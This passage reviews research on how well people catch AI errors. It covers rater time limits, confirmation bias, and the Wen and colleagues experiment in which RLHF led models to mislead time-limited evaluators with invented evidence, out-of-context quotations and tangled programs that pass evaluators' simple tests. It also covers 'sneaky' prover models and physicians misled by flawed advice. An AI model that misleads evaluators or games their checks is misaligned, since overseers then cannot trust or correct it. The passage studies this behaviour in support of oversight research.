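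Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed the data and offer a less encouraging explanation for the MMLU gain. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was correct and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a second dataset from the same team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that long cross-examination exposed the model's errors. They would fit a simpler strategy, where people give their own answer if they know it and otherwise accept the model's.

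By a rough calculation, this strategy could produce the whole gain. Under the earlier know-or-guess assumption, people who score 57.2% alone know about 43% of the answers. If they give those answers and copy the model on the remaining 57%, where it is right 57.2% of the time, they score 75.6%. The actual participants scored 75.4%. The match is this close partly by luck, since the model is probably less accurate on the questions people don't know, which would lower the estimate, while good prompting would raise it.

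The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Message counts don't show who already knew an answer, and hard questions could lead to both long conversations and wrong answers even if nobody followed the simple strategy. The explanation also doesn't fit the QuALITY results, where Recchia and colleagues found no relation between the number of messages and accuracy. Participants there had the story in front of them and could confirm a quotation in seconds. The hopeful reading of Bowman and colleagues is therefore best supported when raters can check the model's claims against a text.

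A developer could still use any gain on MMLU that came from pooling knowledge. But such a gain depends on people having knowledge the model lacks, and there is less of that knowledge each year.

### Seven minutes per question

For their first study, Recchia and colleagues looked for subjects few participants would know. They recruited 192 people through Prolific and gave each of them four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. The assistant was GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. It had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked them directly beforehand.

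Participants knew that the assistant was right most of the time but not always. They gave a first guess, questioned the assistant without using the web, and then gave a final probability for each option. The instructions included methods that had seemed to work for Bowman and colleagues' participants, such as asking for specific facts and restarting the conversation. Participants spent a median of about seven minutes per question.

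The non-experts' first guesses were right 55% of the time, close to chance. After the conversation they were right 71% of the time, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's original answers.

The overall score hides a high miss rate. Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had originally answered wrongly, and only 72 ended with a correct answer. The other 62.5% failed to reject the wrong answer. The overall score implies that participants also rejected, or stayed undecided about, roughly 18% of the model's correct answers. These figures put d′ at about 0.6 or slightly higher, which is poor sensitivity, and c at about 0.6 or higher, which is a clear tendency to approve.

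People detected fewer errors than even the 72 successes suggest. In 20 of them, the assistant had first given the wrong answer but supported the correct one during the conversation. Another 12 happened for reasons such as a participant entering the opposite of what they meant, or learning nothing useful and guessing right. In the remaining 40, about a fifth of all the cases where the model had been wrong, the participant drew out a contradiction or pieced together the correct answer from several replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that this technique could fail against a model whose mistaken beliefs are consistent, or one that deceives competently.

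Before the conversation, half of the participants also read two arguments by the model, one for each option. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned test found no significant benefit. However, they moved less toward the model's original answer and were right more often on the questions where that answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this last comparison, so it needs repeating, though the difference was large (p < 0.001). The result is plausible because someone who reads only the case for the model's answer has to think of the objections alone, and may not know what an objection would look like without training in contract law.

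However, participants who saw the arguments gave less accurate probabilities overall, because the other group trusted the model more and the model was usually right. A developer who cares mainly about catching hidden errors might accept the lower accuracy.

The researchers also told half of the participants about a possible £6 bonus, which made no significant difference. This was a weak test of pay because the bonus did not reward correct answers. Participants could earn it only if GPT-3.5's own accuracy rose by at least ten percentage points when the model later answered other questions by imitating their conversations with the assistant. Nobody earned the bonus, although one person's conversations raised the model's accuracy from 75% to 84.9%.

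### Twenty minutes with a search engine

The second study gave people more time and let them use the web. The participants were 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom who had already done a short version of the task satisfactorily. Over several weeks, each answered 48 questions, 12 each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. The model outputs now came from GPT-4, which wrote out its reasoning and was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

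For each question, participants gave a probability before seeing GPT-4's answer, another after reading it, and a third after about 20 minutes of online research. They recorded their screens and could not use AI tools for the research. A randomly chosen half also received six questions written by GPT-4 whose answers were supposed to help them check its reasoning.

| Group | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
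|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer, then web research | 74% | 4 points |
| GPT-4's answer and research questions, then web research | 73% | 6 points |
| Web research only (10 people) | 73% | 12 points |
| GPT-4 alone | 75% | – |

The research questions did not help. Experts judged that only 28 of the 72 questions written for GPT-4's 12 wrong answers were likely to steer a non-expert in a useful direction. Poor suggestions may also have wasted participants' time.

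Time and the web appear to have helped the small group without AI more than they helped GPQA's non-experts. The group scored 73%, which with two options corresponds to knowing 46% of the answers and guessing the rest. Before seeing GPT-4's answer, the control group in the main experiment gave the correct option a probability of about 53%, converted from their average log-odds. If the web-only group started from a similar level, searching gave them much of what they lacked. Many of these questions had an answer in a published legal rule or a Lojban dictionary, whereas Rein and colleagues wanted GPQA questions that searching would not settle. But the web-only group had just ten people, and the researchers had not assigned them at random, so their average could easily be several points off.

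Individual scores in the web-only group varied widely. Two people scored 87.5% and 89.6%, higher than all 106 participants who saw GPT-4's answers. Two others scored 50% and 58%, lower than 98% of those participants. The scores of participants who saw GPT-4's answers clustered closely around 75%, which is exactly what someone would score by always copying GPT-4. Seeing the answers may have helped the weakest researchers and held back the strongest.

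People in the control group may have caught few of GPT-4's wrong answers, despite spending 20 minutes on each question. Their score of 74% means they caught about 11% of the wrong answers if they accepted 95% of the correct ones, or about 26% if they accepted 90%.

### Why research made people surer of wrong answers

On average, reading GPT-4's answer raised participants' confidence in it, and the research that followed raised it further. This happened even when the answer was wrong, although the total increase was then smaller, so the research did help participants somewhat in telling right answers from wrong ones.

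Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favor information that supports what one already believes. This bias adds to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and discount evidence against it. A participant who has just read a plausible explanation starts by believing it. Most of its individual claims may be true even if its conclusion is false, so checking them one by one mostly yields confirmation.

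One of the Lojban questions shows how misleading that news can be. It asked which of two sentences better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." Both began with the same Lojban words for "At the funeral, I" and differed only in the verb, *klaku* or *krixa*. GPT-4's explanation translated the shared opening, and one of its suggested research questions was whether that translation was correct. Someone who looks it up will find that it is, but because both options share the opening, the right answer depends only on what the two verbs mean.

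Bayes' rule puts this precisely:

new odds = old odds × P(finding | model right) / P(finding | model wrong)

The ratio is 1 for the shared opening, so confirming details in it should not change the odds. Suppose a participant starts at 3 to 1 in favor of the model's answer, confirms five of these details, and treats each as slight support with a ratio of 1.3. The odds rise to about 11 to 1, and confidence rises from 75% to 92%, even though the participant has learned nothing about the conclusion. With more time, the participant could confirm more details and become even more confident.

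The instructions may have encouraged this. The researchers told the first 67 people to spend any leftover time verifying claims in the model's answer that they had not yet checked. The remaining 39 had no such instruction, could stop early or continue past 20 minutes, and received $15 for each correct answer on 45 of the questions, for up to $675 on top of a guaranteed $860. Yet their confidence in wrong answers also rose during research, and their accuracy was 74% to 75%, about the same as before. Few worked longer than 20 minutes. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the bonus because the instructions and the pay changed together and the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two versions.

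Another possible explanation, besides confirmation bias, is that the most accessible material online points to the wrong answers to these 12 questions. This may have misled GPT-4, and it could have misled an unbiased reader too. The web-only group's results are some evidence against this. Its best member got only five of the 48 questions wrong, and so must have correctly answered at least seven of the 12 that GPT-4 got wrong. The runner-up must have correctly answered at least six. A non-expert with a search engine could therefore find the right answer to many of these questions, at least without first reading an argument for the wrong one.

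This suggests having raters research a question before they see the model's answer. One participant in Bowman and colleagues' study did something similar, asking the assistant for facts first so as not to "get primed into believing false answers". Recchia and colleagues did not test having people research first and read GPT-4's answer afterward. Researching first would suit some rating tasks better than others. A rater can look up the proper dose of a drug before reading a model's recommendation, but has to read a long report to know which claims to research.

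## Three minutes per passage and ten minutes per program

In the experiments with lawyers' questions and Lojban, extra time could help only as far as people could learn the subject from the web. Reading comprehension separates the effects of time and knowledge more cleanly, because a short story contains everything a rater needs to judge an answer about it, and a fluent reader with enough time can usually find it.

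### The same readers with and without a clock

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) relied on this for its 6,737 multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words, most of them science fiction stories. The team gave a reading test to 148 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, and invited the 45 who passed to answer the questions under two sets of rules.

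Under the timed rules, a worker could study a question and its four options for as long as they liked before opening the passage. The passage then stayed on the screen for 40 seconds, long enough to skim it or search for a keyword, and the worker had 5 more seconds to choose an answer. Under the untimed rules, a worker read one passage, answered all 20 questions about it, and answered three more questions about the quality of each one. This took 50 to 60 minutes. Workers in both versions received a bonus for correct answers and earned roughly $16 to $17 an hour.

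| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Blind guessing | 25% |
| 45 seconds, first round of the project | 39.5% |
| 45 seconds, all rounds | 48.2% |
| 45 seconds, last round | 58.4% |
| No time limit, individual workers | 91.2% |
| No time limit, majority of three new workers | 93.5% |

Assuming that workers guessed whenever they didn't know an answer, the hurried workers knew about 31% of the answers and the unhurried ones about 88%. The team labeled a question "hard" if most of the hurried workers got it wrong, and half of the questions were hard. The majority vote of new workers without a time limit was correct on 89.1% of the hard questions and 97.0% of the easy ones. Most of the questions that hurried readers get wrong can therefore be answered without special knowledge by someone who has finished the story.

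The design partly explains the size of the gap. Writers earned a bonus of $1.20 for each clear question that most hurried workers got wrong, so they had a reason to write questions that workers could not answer by skimming. The 91.2% is also slightly inflated, because it measures agreement with a gold label that the same workers helped to set. The 93.5% is not inflated in this way, because those workers had no part in setting the labels.

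Hurried workers also improved with practice, gaining 19 points between the first round and the last even though their time limit stayed the same. Pang and colleagues think this was probably because they found better ways to search. The effect of a time limit depends on how practiced the rater is at working within it.

The untimed workers also spent less time per question than it might seem. An hour for 20 questions is about three minutes each, even counting the extra questions about quality. But these workers read each story once and used it to answer all 20 questions. A rater who gets three minutes and a new passage for every question spends the same time per verdict but never finishes a story. For a company that pays for rating, grouping questions by document could help as much as a longer time limit.

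### One, two and five minutes

Slightly extending a very short time limit may not improve accuracy. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 crowdworkers 90 seconds with a QuALITY passage and two possible answers. In a pilot with a smaller group, they tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds and found almost no difference in accuracy, though people did slightly worse with 120 seconds than with 90.

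Most workers in the main study did not use their full 90 seconds. The median time was 69 seconds when they had only the passage, and under a minute when they also had excerpts a writer had chosen as evidence. Workers who took longer on average were no more accurate, but this is weak evidence about the value of time because slow workers may have found the task harder.

The same team raised the limit to five minutes in a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). The judges were the better-performing half of 32 freelancers. With the passage and the excerpts, they chose the right answer in 74.8% of cases and the wrong one in 17.1%, and declined to answer the rest. When they also read an argument for each answer, written by people who had read the story, they were right in 72.8% of cases and wrong in 20.4%. The difference was not statistically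 significant, and there was no evidence that the arguments helped.

Bowman and colleagues' unassisted participants had five minutes and scored 48.6%. Pang and colleagues' workers scored almost exactly the same in 45 seconds, though the people and the selection of questions were different.

A possible explanation for these results is that readers who don't have time to finish the story search it instead, and find most of what they will find in the first minute or so. More time then helps little until they have enough to read the whole text. This is a guess, because it combines studies that differed in their readers, questions and number of options, and none of them tested the same people on the same material at every limit from 45 seconds to an hour.

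### How Wen and colleagues tested evaluators

The workers in these studies answered questions. A rater who judges a language model's output also has to resist being swayed by the model's argument for its answer, and RLHF may make that argument more persuasive. Wen and colleagues measured how well people with limited time judged a model's answers to reading questions and the programs it wrote, both before and after the model was trained with RLHF.

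The reading questions came from QuALITY, but each kept only the correct option and the most tempting wrong one. A 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 chose an answer and argued for it. An evaluator saw the question, both options, the passage and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was correct. The paper cites the two-turn study as a precedent for this limit, although judges in that study had five minutes.

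The programming task used problems from APPS, which come with ready-made tests, and a 7-billion-parameter coding model. Evaluators had ten minutes per program. They could write their own tests and run the program on them, but the interface blocked copying so that they could not paste the code into ChatGPT.

The evaluators were better than an ordinary crowd. For the reading task, the team hired 45 freelancers, all native English speakers and mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, and tested each on ten arguments. It kept 35, dropping people who were often wrong or who agreed with whatever the model argued. For programming, it hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science and electronic engineering, and kept 10 after removing those who submitted chatbot-style answers or wrote careless tests. No evaluator knew whether an output came from the model before or after training, or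 judged the same question twice.

Pay depended on being right. A reading verdict earned $3 if it was correct and $1.50 if not. For programs, evaluators also had to say how sure they were:

| Verdict on a program | Pay |
|---|---|
| Correct, 100% confident | $9 |
| Correct, 75% confident | $4 |
| Unsure | $2 |
| Wrong, 75% confident | $2 |
| Wrong, 100% confident | $1 |

This schedule encourages evaluators to check programs but not to admit doubt. An evaluator whose verdict has probability p of being right can expect 1 + 8p dollars for claiming certainty, 2 + 2p for claiming 75% confidence and 2 for answering "unsure". Claiming certainty pays best whenever p is above one in six, so it always pays best for the verdict the evaluator thinks more likely. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage the "unsure" option, and they warn readers not to treat the stated confidence as a probability. Evaluators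 also lose the same amount for approving a flawed program as for rejecting a sound one, so the schedule gives them no special incentive to avoid misses.

### Miss rates before and after training

The team trained the reading model in two separate runs, each with a different reward model. One reward model had been trained on people's judgments of answers with arguments, which Khan, Hughes and colleagues collected without a time limit for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The other had been trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where anonymous users compare two models' answers and pick the better one. There were too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

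| Source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Miss rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: judgments without a time limit | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading: Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs: two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models became hardly any more correct, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. To keep the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues calculated the miss rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Their sampling plan implies about 100 such questions per comparison, which gives each miss rate a margin of error of roughly ten points either way. The increases are too large to be explained by that margin. They were also widespread, with error rates rising for 71% and 76% of the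 evaluators in the two reading comparisons and for 90% of the programmers.

Before training, evaluators on the reading task chose the wrong one of two answers more than 40% of the time, even with the passage in front of them. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. After training on the judgments made without a time limit, the evaluators' error rate rose above 50%.

A rise in misses could mean that evaluators had become more lenient or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the Chatbot Arena run, about half of the model's answers were wrong both before and after training. Combined with the rates in the table, this implies that the false alarm rate fell from about 35% to about 26%, d′ fell from about 0.5 to 0.1, and c rose from about 0.15 to 0.6. So the evaluators became more lenient and also lost most of the little sensitivity they had. These estimates are rough because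 the miss rates and error rates come from overlapping but different sets of questions.

The evaluators' comments help explain the loss. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves, for instance by defending one option and then concluding in favor of the other. An evaluator can notice that without opening the passage. After training, the arguments were more consistent. The model had also made up evidence before training, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant, whereas the evidence it made up after training looked relevant. On a question about open-access publishing, an evaluator cited the trained model's invented statistics as the reason for agreeing with it. The model also quoted real sentences out of context, which an evaluator can detect only by reading the surrounding text.

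Some of these flaws take much longer to find than others. Evaluators can spot a contradiction by reading the argument alone, and they can use a browser's search function to find within seconds that a quotation is not in the passage. They may have to read most of the story to find out that a genuine quotation is misleading. Training made the quickest checks less useful, but evaluators still had three minutes.

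### Programs that passed the evaluators' tests

The programming task shows more precisely how outputs came to fit evaluators' habits. In a pilot, Wen and colleagues found that evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, avoiding things like very large numbers. The team therefore chose the two-test reward to imitate this testing. The reward's correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between evaluators and higher than the 0.49 for actual correctness.

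After training, the model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while before training they typically failed the first. Training used only the results of the two simple tests chosen in advance, not the evaluators' tests, but learning to pass some simple tests also helps a model pass others.

In one case, the trained model's program passed 32.6% of the benchmark's tests and the untrained model's program passed 58.1%. The evaluator rejected the better program because its clear layout made a missing condition easy to see. The worse program was too tangled to follow, so the evaluator wrote three tests, and the program passed all of them. These tests were much easier than the benchmark's average. The program would have had about a 3.5% chance (0.326 cubed) of passing three tests drawn at random from the benchmark.

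In another problem, the program must determine whether a ticket clerk can give change to a line of customers who pay with notes of 25, 50 or 100 rubles. The untrained model's program looked up the two previous customers even when there were none. This is a classic mistake that experienced programmers scan for, and evaluators caught it immediately. The trained model's program had no such mistake but was still wrong. It passed five tests, and evaluators approved it.

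The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had more branching paths and fewer helper functions, the small named pieces that programmers use to divide up a task. This led evaluators to rely less on following the logic and more on testing, where the model had the advantage.

More time probably wouldn't have solved this. An evaluator with half an hour could write fifteen simple tests instead of five, but a program that handles the simple cases would probably pass most of them. A test for the right edge case would expose the flaw, but thinking of that test takes skill as well as time.

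### What the time measurements show

Wen and colleagues recorded evaluators' working time to rule out the explanation that evaluators had put less effort into the trained model's outputs. They found no drop in effort. On the reading task, evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. On the programming task, they spent an average of 558 seconds on the trained model's output and 540 on the untrained model's, and they wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs, which were also more varied tests.

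The time limits were tight. Evaluators spent an average of at least 90% of the allowed ten minutes on a program, so many must have run out of time or come close. The 18-second difference therefore probably understates how much longer the trained model's programs would have taken to evaluate without a time limit. Nobody can estimate the difference for the reading task, because every evaluator used the full three minutes in both conditions.

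The time limit stayed fixed while the time needed to refute an output seems to have grown. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) deliberately made some outputs easier to check and others harder. They trained "helpful" models to write correct solutions that a small checking model would accept, and "sneaky" models to write wrong solutions that it would also accept. As training went on, people with limited time judged the helpful models' solutions more accurately and the sneaky models' solutions less accurately. A time limit that is ample for one model's outputs can therefore be too short for another's, even on the same kind of problem.

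### Ratings made without a time limit

Misses rose by 24.1 points in the reading run based on ratings from Khan and colleagues' judges, who were told to do their best and had no time limit. They rose by 23.5 points in the run based on ratings from Chatbot Arena, where Wen and colleagues believe users often spend about a minute on a verdict. The similar increases seem to suggest that hurried ratings were not the main reason that training rewarded misleading arguments. If they had been, the run based on unhurried ratings should have done less damage.

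This suggests that removing the time limit does not by itself remove the reward for a convincing wrong answer. The evidence is far from decisive, though, partly because the judges could not read the text they were asked about. Khan and colleagues were studying how well people can judge debates between models about a text that only the models have read. Their judges had plenty of time, but they had only the models' arguments and a tool that marked whether each quotation really appeared in the text. QuALITY's untimed workers, by contrast, owed their accuracy to reading the passage. Khan and colleagues also found that judges were easier to mislead when they heard from only one adviser than when two models argued against each other, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators saw only a single argument.

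Even if the judgments were sound, the reward model may learn to reward features that often accompanied the judges' approval, such as an assured tone or plenty of quotations, without learning to check the outputs as the judges did. The language model can then exploit those features.

The final evaluators still had only three minutes when judging either run. Evaluators with an hour might have rejected most of the wrong answers from both. The two sets of ratings differed in more than time. One consisted of verdicts on single answers to reading questions, and the other of choices between two chatbot answers on any subject. A proper test would have the same people rate the same answers with and without a short time limit, train one model on each set of ratings, and have people check both models' outputs without a limit.

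### A control run trained on correct answers

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a perfect reward, given to the reading model only for choosing the correct answer and to the programming model only for passing every test. Evaluators then judged the outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions. The models became more accurate, and the miss rate rose far less than in the main runs.

Evaluators in the control run had the same time limits, so hurried checking alone cannot explain the large increases in the main runs, which must have come mostly from what training rewarded. Hurried checking better explains why evaluators approved 30% to 47% of wrong outputs before any RLHF.

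On programs, evaluators of the control model became more confident and their confidence matched their accuracy better, as a developer would hope. On the reading questions, the reward covered only the answer choice, so the model's arguments did not improve. Evaluators found them unconvincing and often said they were unsure, which counted as a rejection. The low miss rate on these questions therefore comes partly from general doubt and does not mean that evaluators found the errors.

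### The case against the training set-up

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll dispute how much the main runs show about RLHF as companies practice it. They first posted their critique on the forum LessWrong in December 2025 and later published it on ICLR Blogposts as *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had set out to extend the experiment and found problems when they inspected its code.

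Their main objection is that neither reward model for the reading task had access to the story. Each received only the question, the two answers and the language model's argument, so it could not check the argument against the text. During training, the language model itself received only the beginning of each story, less than a tenth of an average passage. The critics used GPT-4o to check whether these fragments contained enough information to answer the questions, and it classified 86% to 88% of them as insufficient. A language model trained this way has little to learn except how to sound right. When the critics repeated the original training, their models ended up giving the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

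They then repaired the Chatbot Arena run by giving both models the full story, switching to the newer Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and having it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original run. When they used the newer model and prompts with the shortened stories, accuracy remained close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Part of the original result may therefore depend on the older model or the wording of its instructions.

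According to the critics, Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, since real raters cannot check a long article for every answer either. That is true of many rating jobs, but the reward model then represents a rater with no time to open the passage at all, while evaluators with three minutes can at least search for a quotation. The reading runs therefore don't show what a model would learn from three-minute ratings. The repaired run suggests that access to the evidence greatly affects what training rewards, though its judge was a program that can take in a whole story, which hurried people cannot do.

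This objection applies less to the programming result. The critics found that the training code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). These limits might have pushed the model toward dense, unreadable code, but the critics did not test whether they did. The control run probably had the same limits. If so, the limits cannot be the whole explanation, because evaluators judged the control model's programs with more confidence and better calibration.

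The critics did not repeat the human evaluation, and none of their objections affects what it measured. Screened and reasonably paid readers with three minutes approved about two-thirds of the wrong arguments, whatever made those arguments persuasive. However, the critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF would produce such arguments by accident.

### Evaluators and limits that nobody has compared

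Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study evaluators of differing ability. All of their readers were experienced and all of their programmers knew Python well, but no group was made up of, for example, professional software testers. They also used only one time limit for each task, which they describe as decent but not excessive. Their experiment therefore does not show how many misses a more skilled evaluator or a longer limit would have prevented.

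The earlier results suggest that more time would affect the two tasks differently. Readers with no time limit answer more than 90% of QuALITY questions correctly without help, so people who finished the story would probably reject most wrong answers, however well the model argued. Seeing the argument first might still hinder some of them, as it may have done in Recchia and colleagues' second study. For programs, the evaluators who would benefit most from a longer limit are probably those who can think of the difficult cases.

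No published study appears to have tested these predictions. As of October 2026, the closest follow-up to the experiment is the critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, which varied the models and what they could read but not the human raters or their time limits.

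## Scientists, doctors and programmers checking answers in their own field

Someone who wrote a scientific paper is best placed to judge an answer about it. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, had ten scientists and engineers check a model's answers about their own work. Other teams have tested physicians on medical cases and experienced programmers on code. Lack of knowledge should be the least likely reason for such experts to miss an error, so the errors they still overlook can help reveal other causes.

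### Scientists reading about their own papers

In the first step of Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study, two scientists wrote 68 questions about their own papers and a model answered them. The research team then sorted the model's mistakes into 20 patterns.

The main test used ten other experts from NASA's Langley Research Center, who had between 10 and 45 years of research experience. Each chose three of their own papers and wrote 12 questions about them. Mixtral 8x7B, a fairly small open model, answered the questions using passages that a search program had picked from the papers. In a two-hour session, each expert first read the answers and pointed out whatever seemed wrong, then checked them again using 34 questions based on the list.

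The table shows how many of the ten experts named each kind of error. The second column appears to count only people who had not already named that kind of error. "Hallucination" is the usual term for content that a model invents.

| Kind of error | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterprets the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Right idea, wrong details | 8 | 2 |
| Misses the main point | 8 | 1 |
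| Misinterprets the question | 8 | 1 |
| Hallucination of any kind | 6 | 4 |
| Invented term or acronym | 1 | 0 |
| Invented number or measurement | 1 | 0 |
| Invented page, section or table number | 1 | 2 |
| Invented citation, or part of one | 1 | 8 |

Without help, the experts were good at noticing scientific errors. One had asked how a safety system performs in normal operation and noticed that the model had wrongly counted a crash as normal operation. Another rejected a definition that would sound competent to most readers but listed diffraction as just one of several processes behind a diffractive optic, when diffraction is the principle on which the device works.

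The experts were poor at noticing invented references. The model made up journal names, authors and the identification numbers that publishers assign to articles, but only one of the ten experts deliberately checked any of these. Otherwise, experts noticed wrong references only by chance, as when one spotted a mistake in their own name. With the list, eight more experts found invented citations according to the table, though the paper's text names only five. Checking whether a reference exists requires a search engine but no scientific training, so a crowdworker could have caught the error these experts missed most.

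Martin-Boyle and colleagues suspect that the experts did not know that models invent citations, and that checking them was too much work in a timed session. The time limit matters because the experts' second look gave them more time as well as a list. By then they had also had practice with the model's answers. No group reread the answers without a list, so the effect of the list cannot be separated from the effects of extra time and practice.

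The pattern of new finds suggests that the list helped, not just the extra time. Eight more experts found errors in citations, while for every other kind of error the increase was four or fewer. But the experts had already named most of the other common errors, which left little room for improvement on those. There was more room on invented terms and numbers, yet nobody found any more of them. Perhaps the other experts' answers contained none, or perhaps checking a number against a paper takes longer than looking up a reference.

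The figures count people, not errors, so they do not give a miss rate. Nobody established how many errors the answers contained or whether all the additional errors the experts reported were real. A question about invented citations could also prompt a false alarm. The experts found the 34 questions tiring, which limits how many a company could ask.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomized trial of automation bias among physicians, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 participants, all registered in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, about 12 minutes each, and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations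 and conventional sources as they wished.

Half of the physicians received ChatGPT's unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in then scored the participants' reasoning, including their evidence for and against each diagnosis and the next steps they proposed.

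| Measure | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because half the cases had none. If the two groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, the adjusted loss on the altered ones was about 28 points in reasoning and 37 points in correct diagnoses. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger for physicians who read the advice.

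The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may come from AI helping the first group rather than errors harming the second. If physicians in the second group would have scored 73% alone, the bad advice did not lower their scores. Other evidence suggests that wrong advice does harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced accuracy below what participants achieved without them.

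The trial also cannot show whether the 20 hours of training helped, because every participant received it. The physicians were making a diagnosis and did not have to approve or reject the advice. A rater whose only task is to judge the model's answer might examine it more closely.

Knowledge of the field does offer some protection against flawed outputs. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to standard risk categories after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestion was correct in the first ten cases and wrong in 12 of the next 40. The table shows the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly.

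| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was correct, but the most experienced group was more than twice as accurate as the least experienced when it was wrong. A company that tested its raters only on sound outputs would therefore see little benefit from hiring the most experienced group. Even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions wrong. Suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, which may not be the rate a radiologist would meet in practice.

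Differences in training mattered more in a small simulation in which about 20 radiology residents read written breast-imaging cases with risk estimates from a language model. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports an odds ratio of 0.09 for automation bias in the more trained residents compared with the less trained. If half of the less trained residents followed a wrong estimate, that ratio would imply that about 8% of the more trained ones did. The paper notes that the result needs to be replicated, since the effect is large and the sample small.

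Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both clinicians and laypeople were more likely to follow an AI suggestion if they saw it before forming their own judgment. This adds support to the idea, from Recchia and colleagues' experiments, that raters should work on a question before reading the model's answer.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a different remedy in a successor to the 2025 trial. In it, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases using recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and traffic light for each case. The researchers based these ratings on the average verdict of three language models from different families. Physicians who received the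 cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Both groups in the successor trial received flawed advice, so the 7.6-point difference measures the benefit of the cues, not the harm from the errors. The trial does not show which of the cues helped. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped because it could direct a physician's attention to a particular case, whereas a general accuracy figure applies equally to all six. It would be less useful when all three rating models share an error, because they could then rate a wrong recommendation highly.

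### Programmers with fifty minutes per program

Programmers can test an answer on the spot by running the code, which doctors and scientists can rarely do with answers in their fields. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied contractors whom OpenAI paid to review programs written by ChatGPT. The contractors came from the same pool that supplied ChatGPT's training data and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline a task. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program, five times the limit in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment.

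OpenAI compared the contractors' written reviews with those of CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that it had trained to point out faults in code. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did.

McAleese and colleagues give three reasons for the contractors' results, in order of importance. The contractors made fewer comments per review than the models. They sometimes did not know the relevant field, such as a particular Python library. Some of the bugs were also hard to find. Because 50 minutes leaves time for a long list of comments, the first reason suggests that many contractors stopped after finding a few problems, or never considered certain parts of the program.

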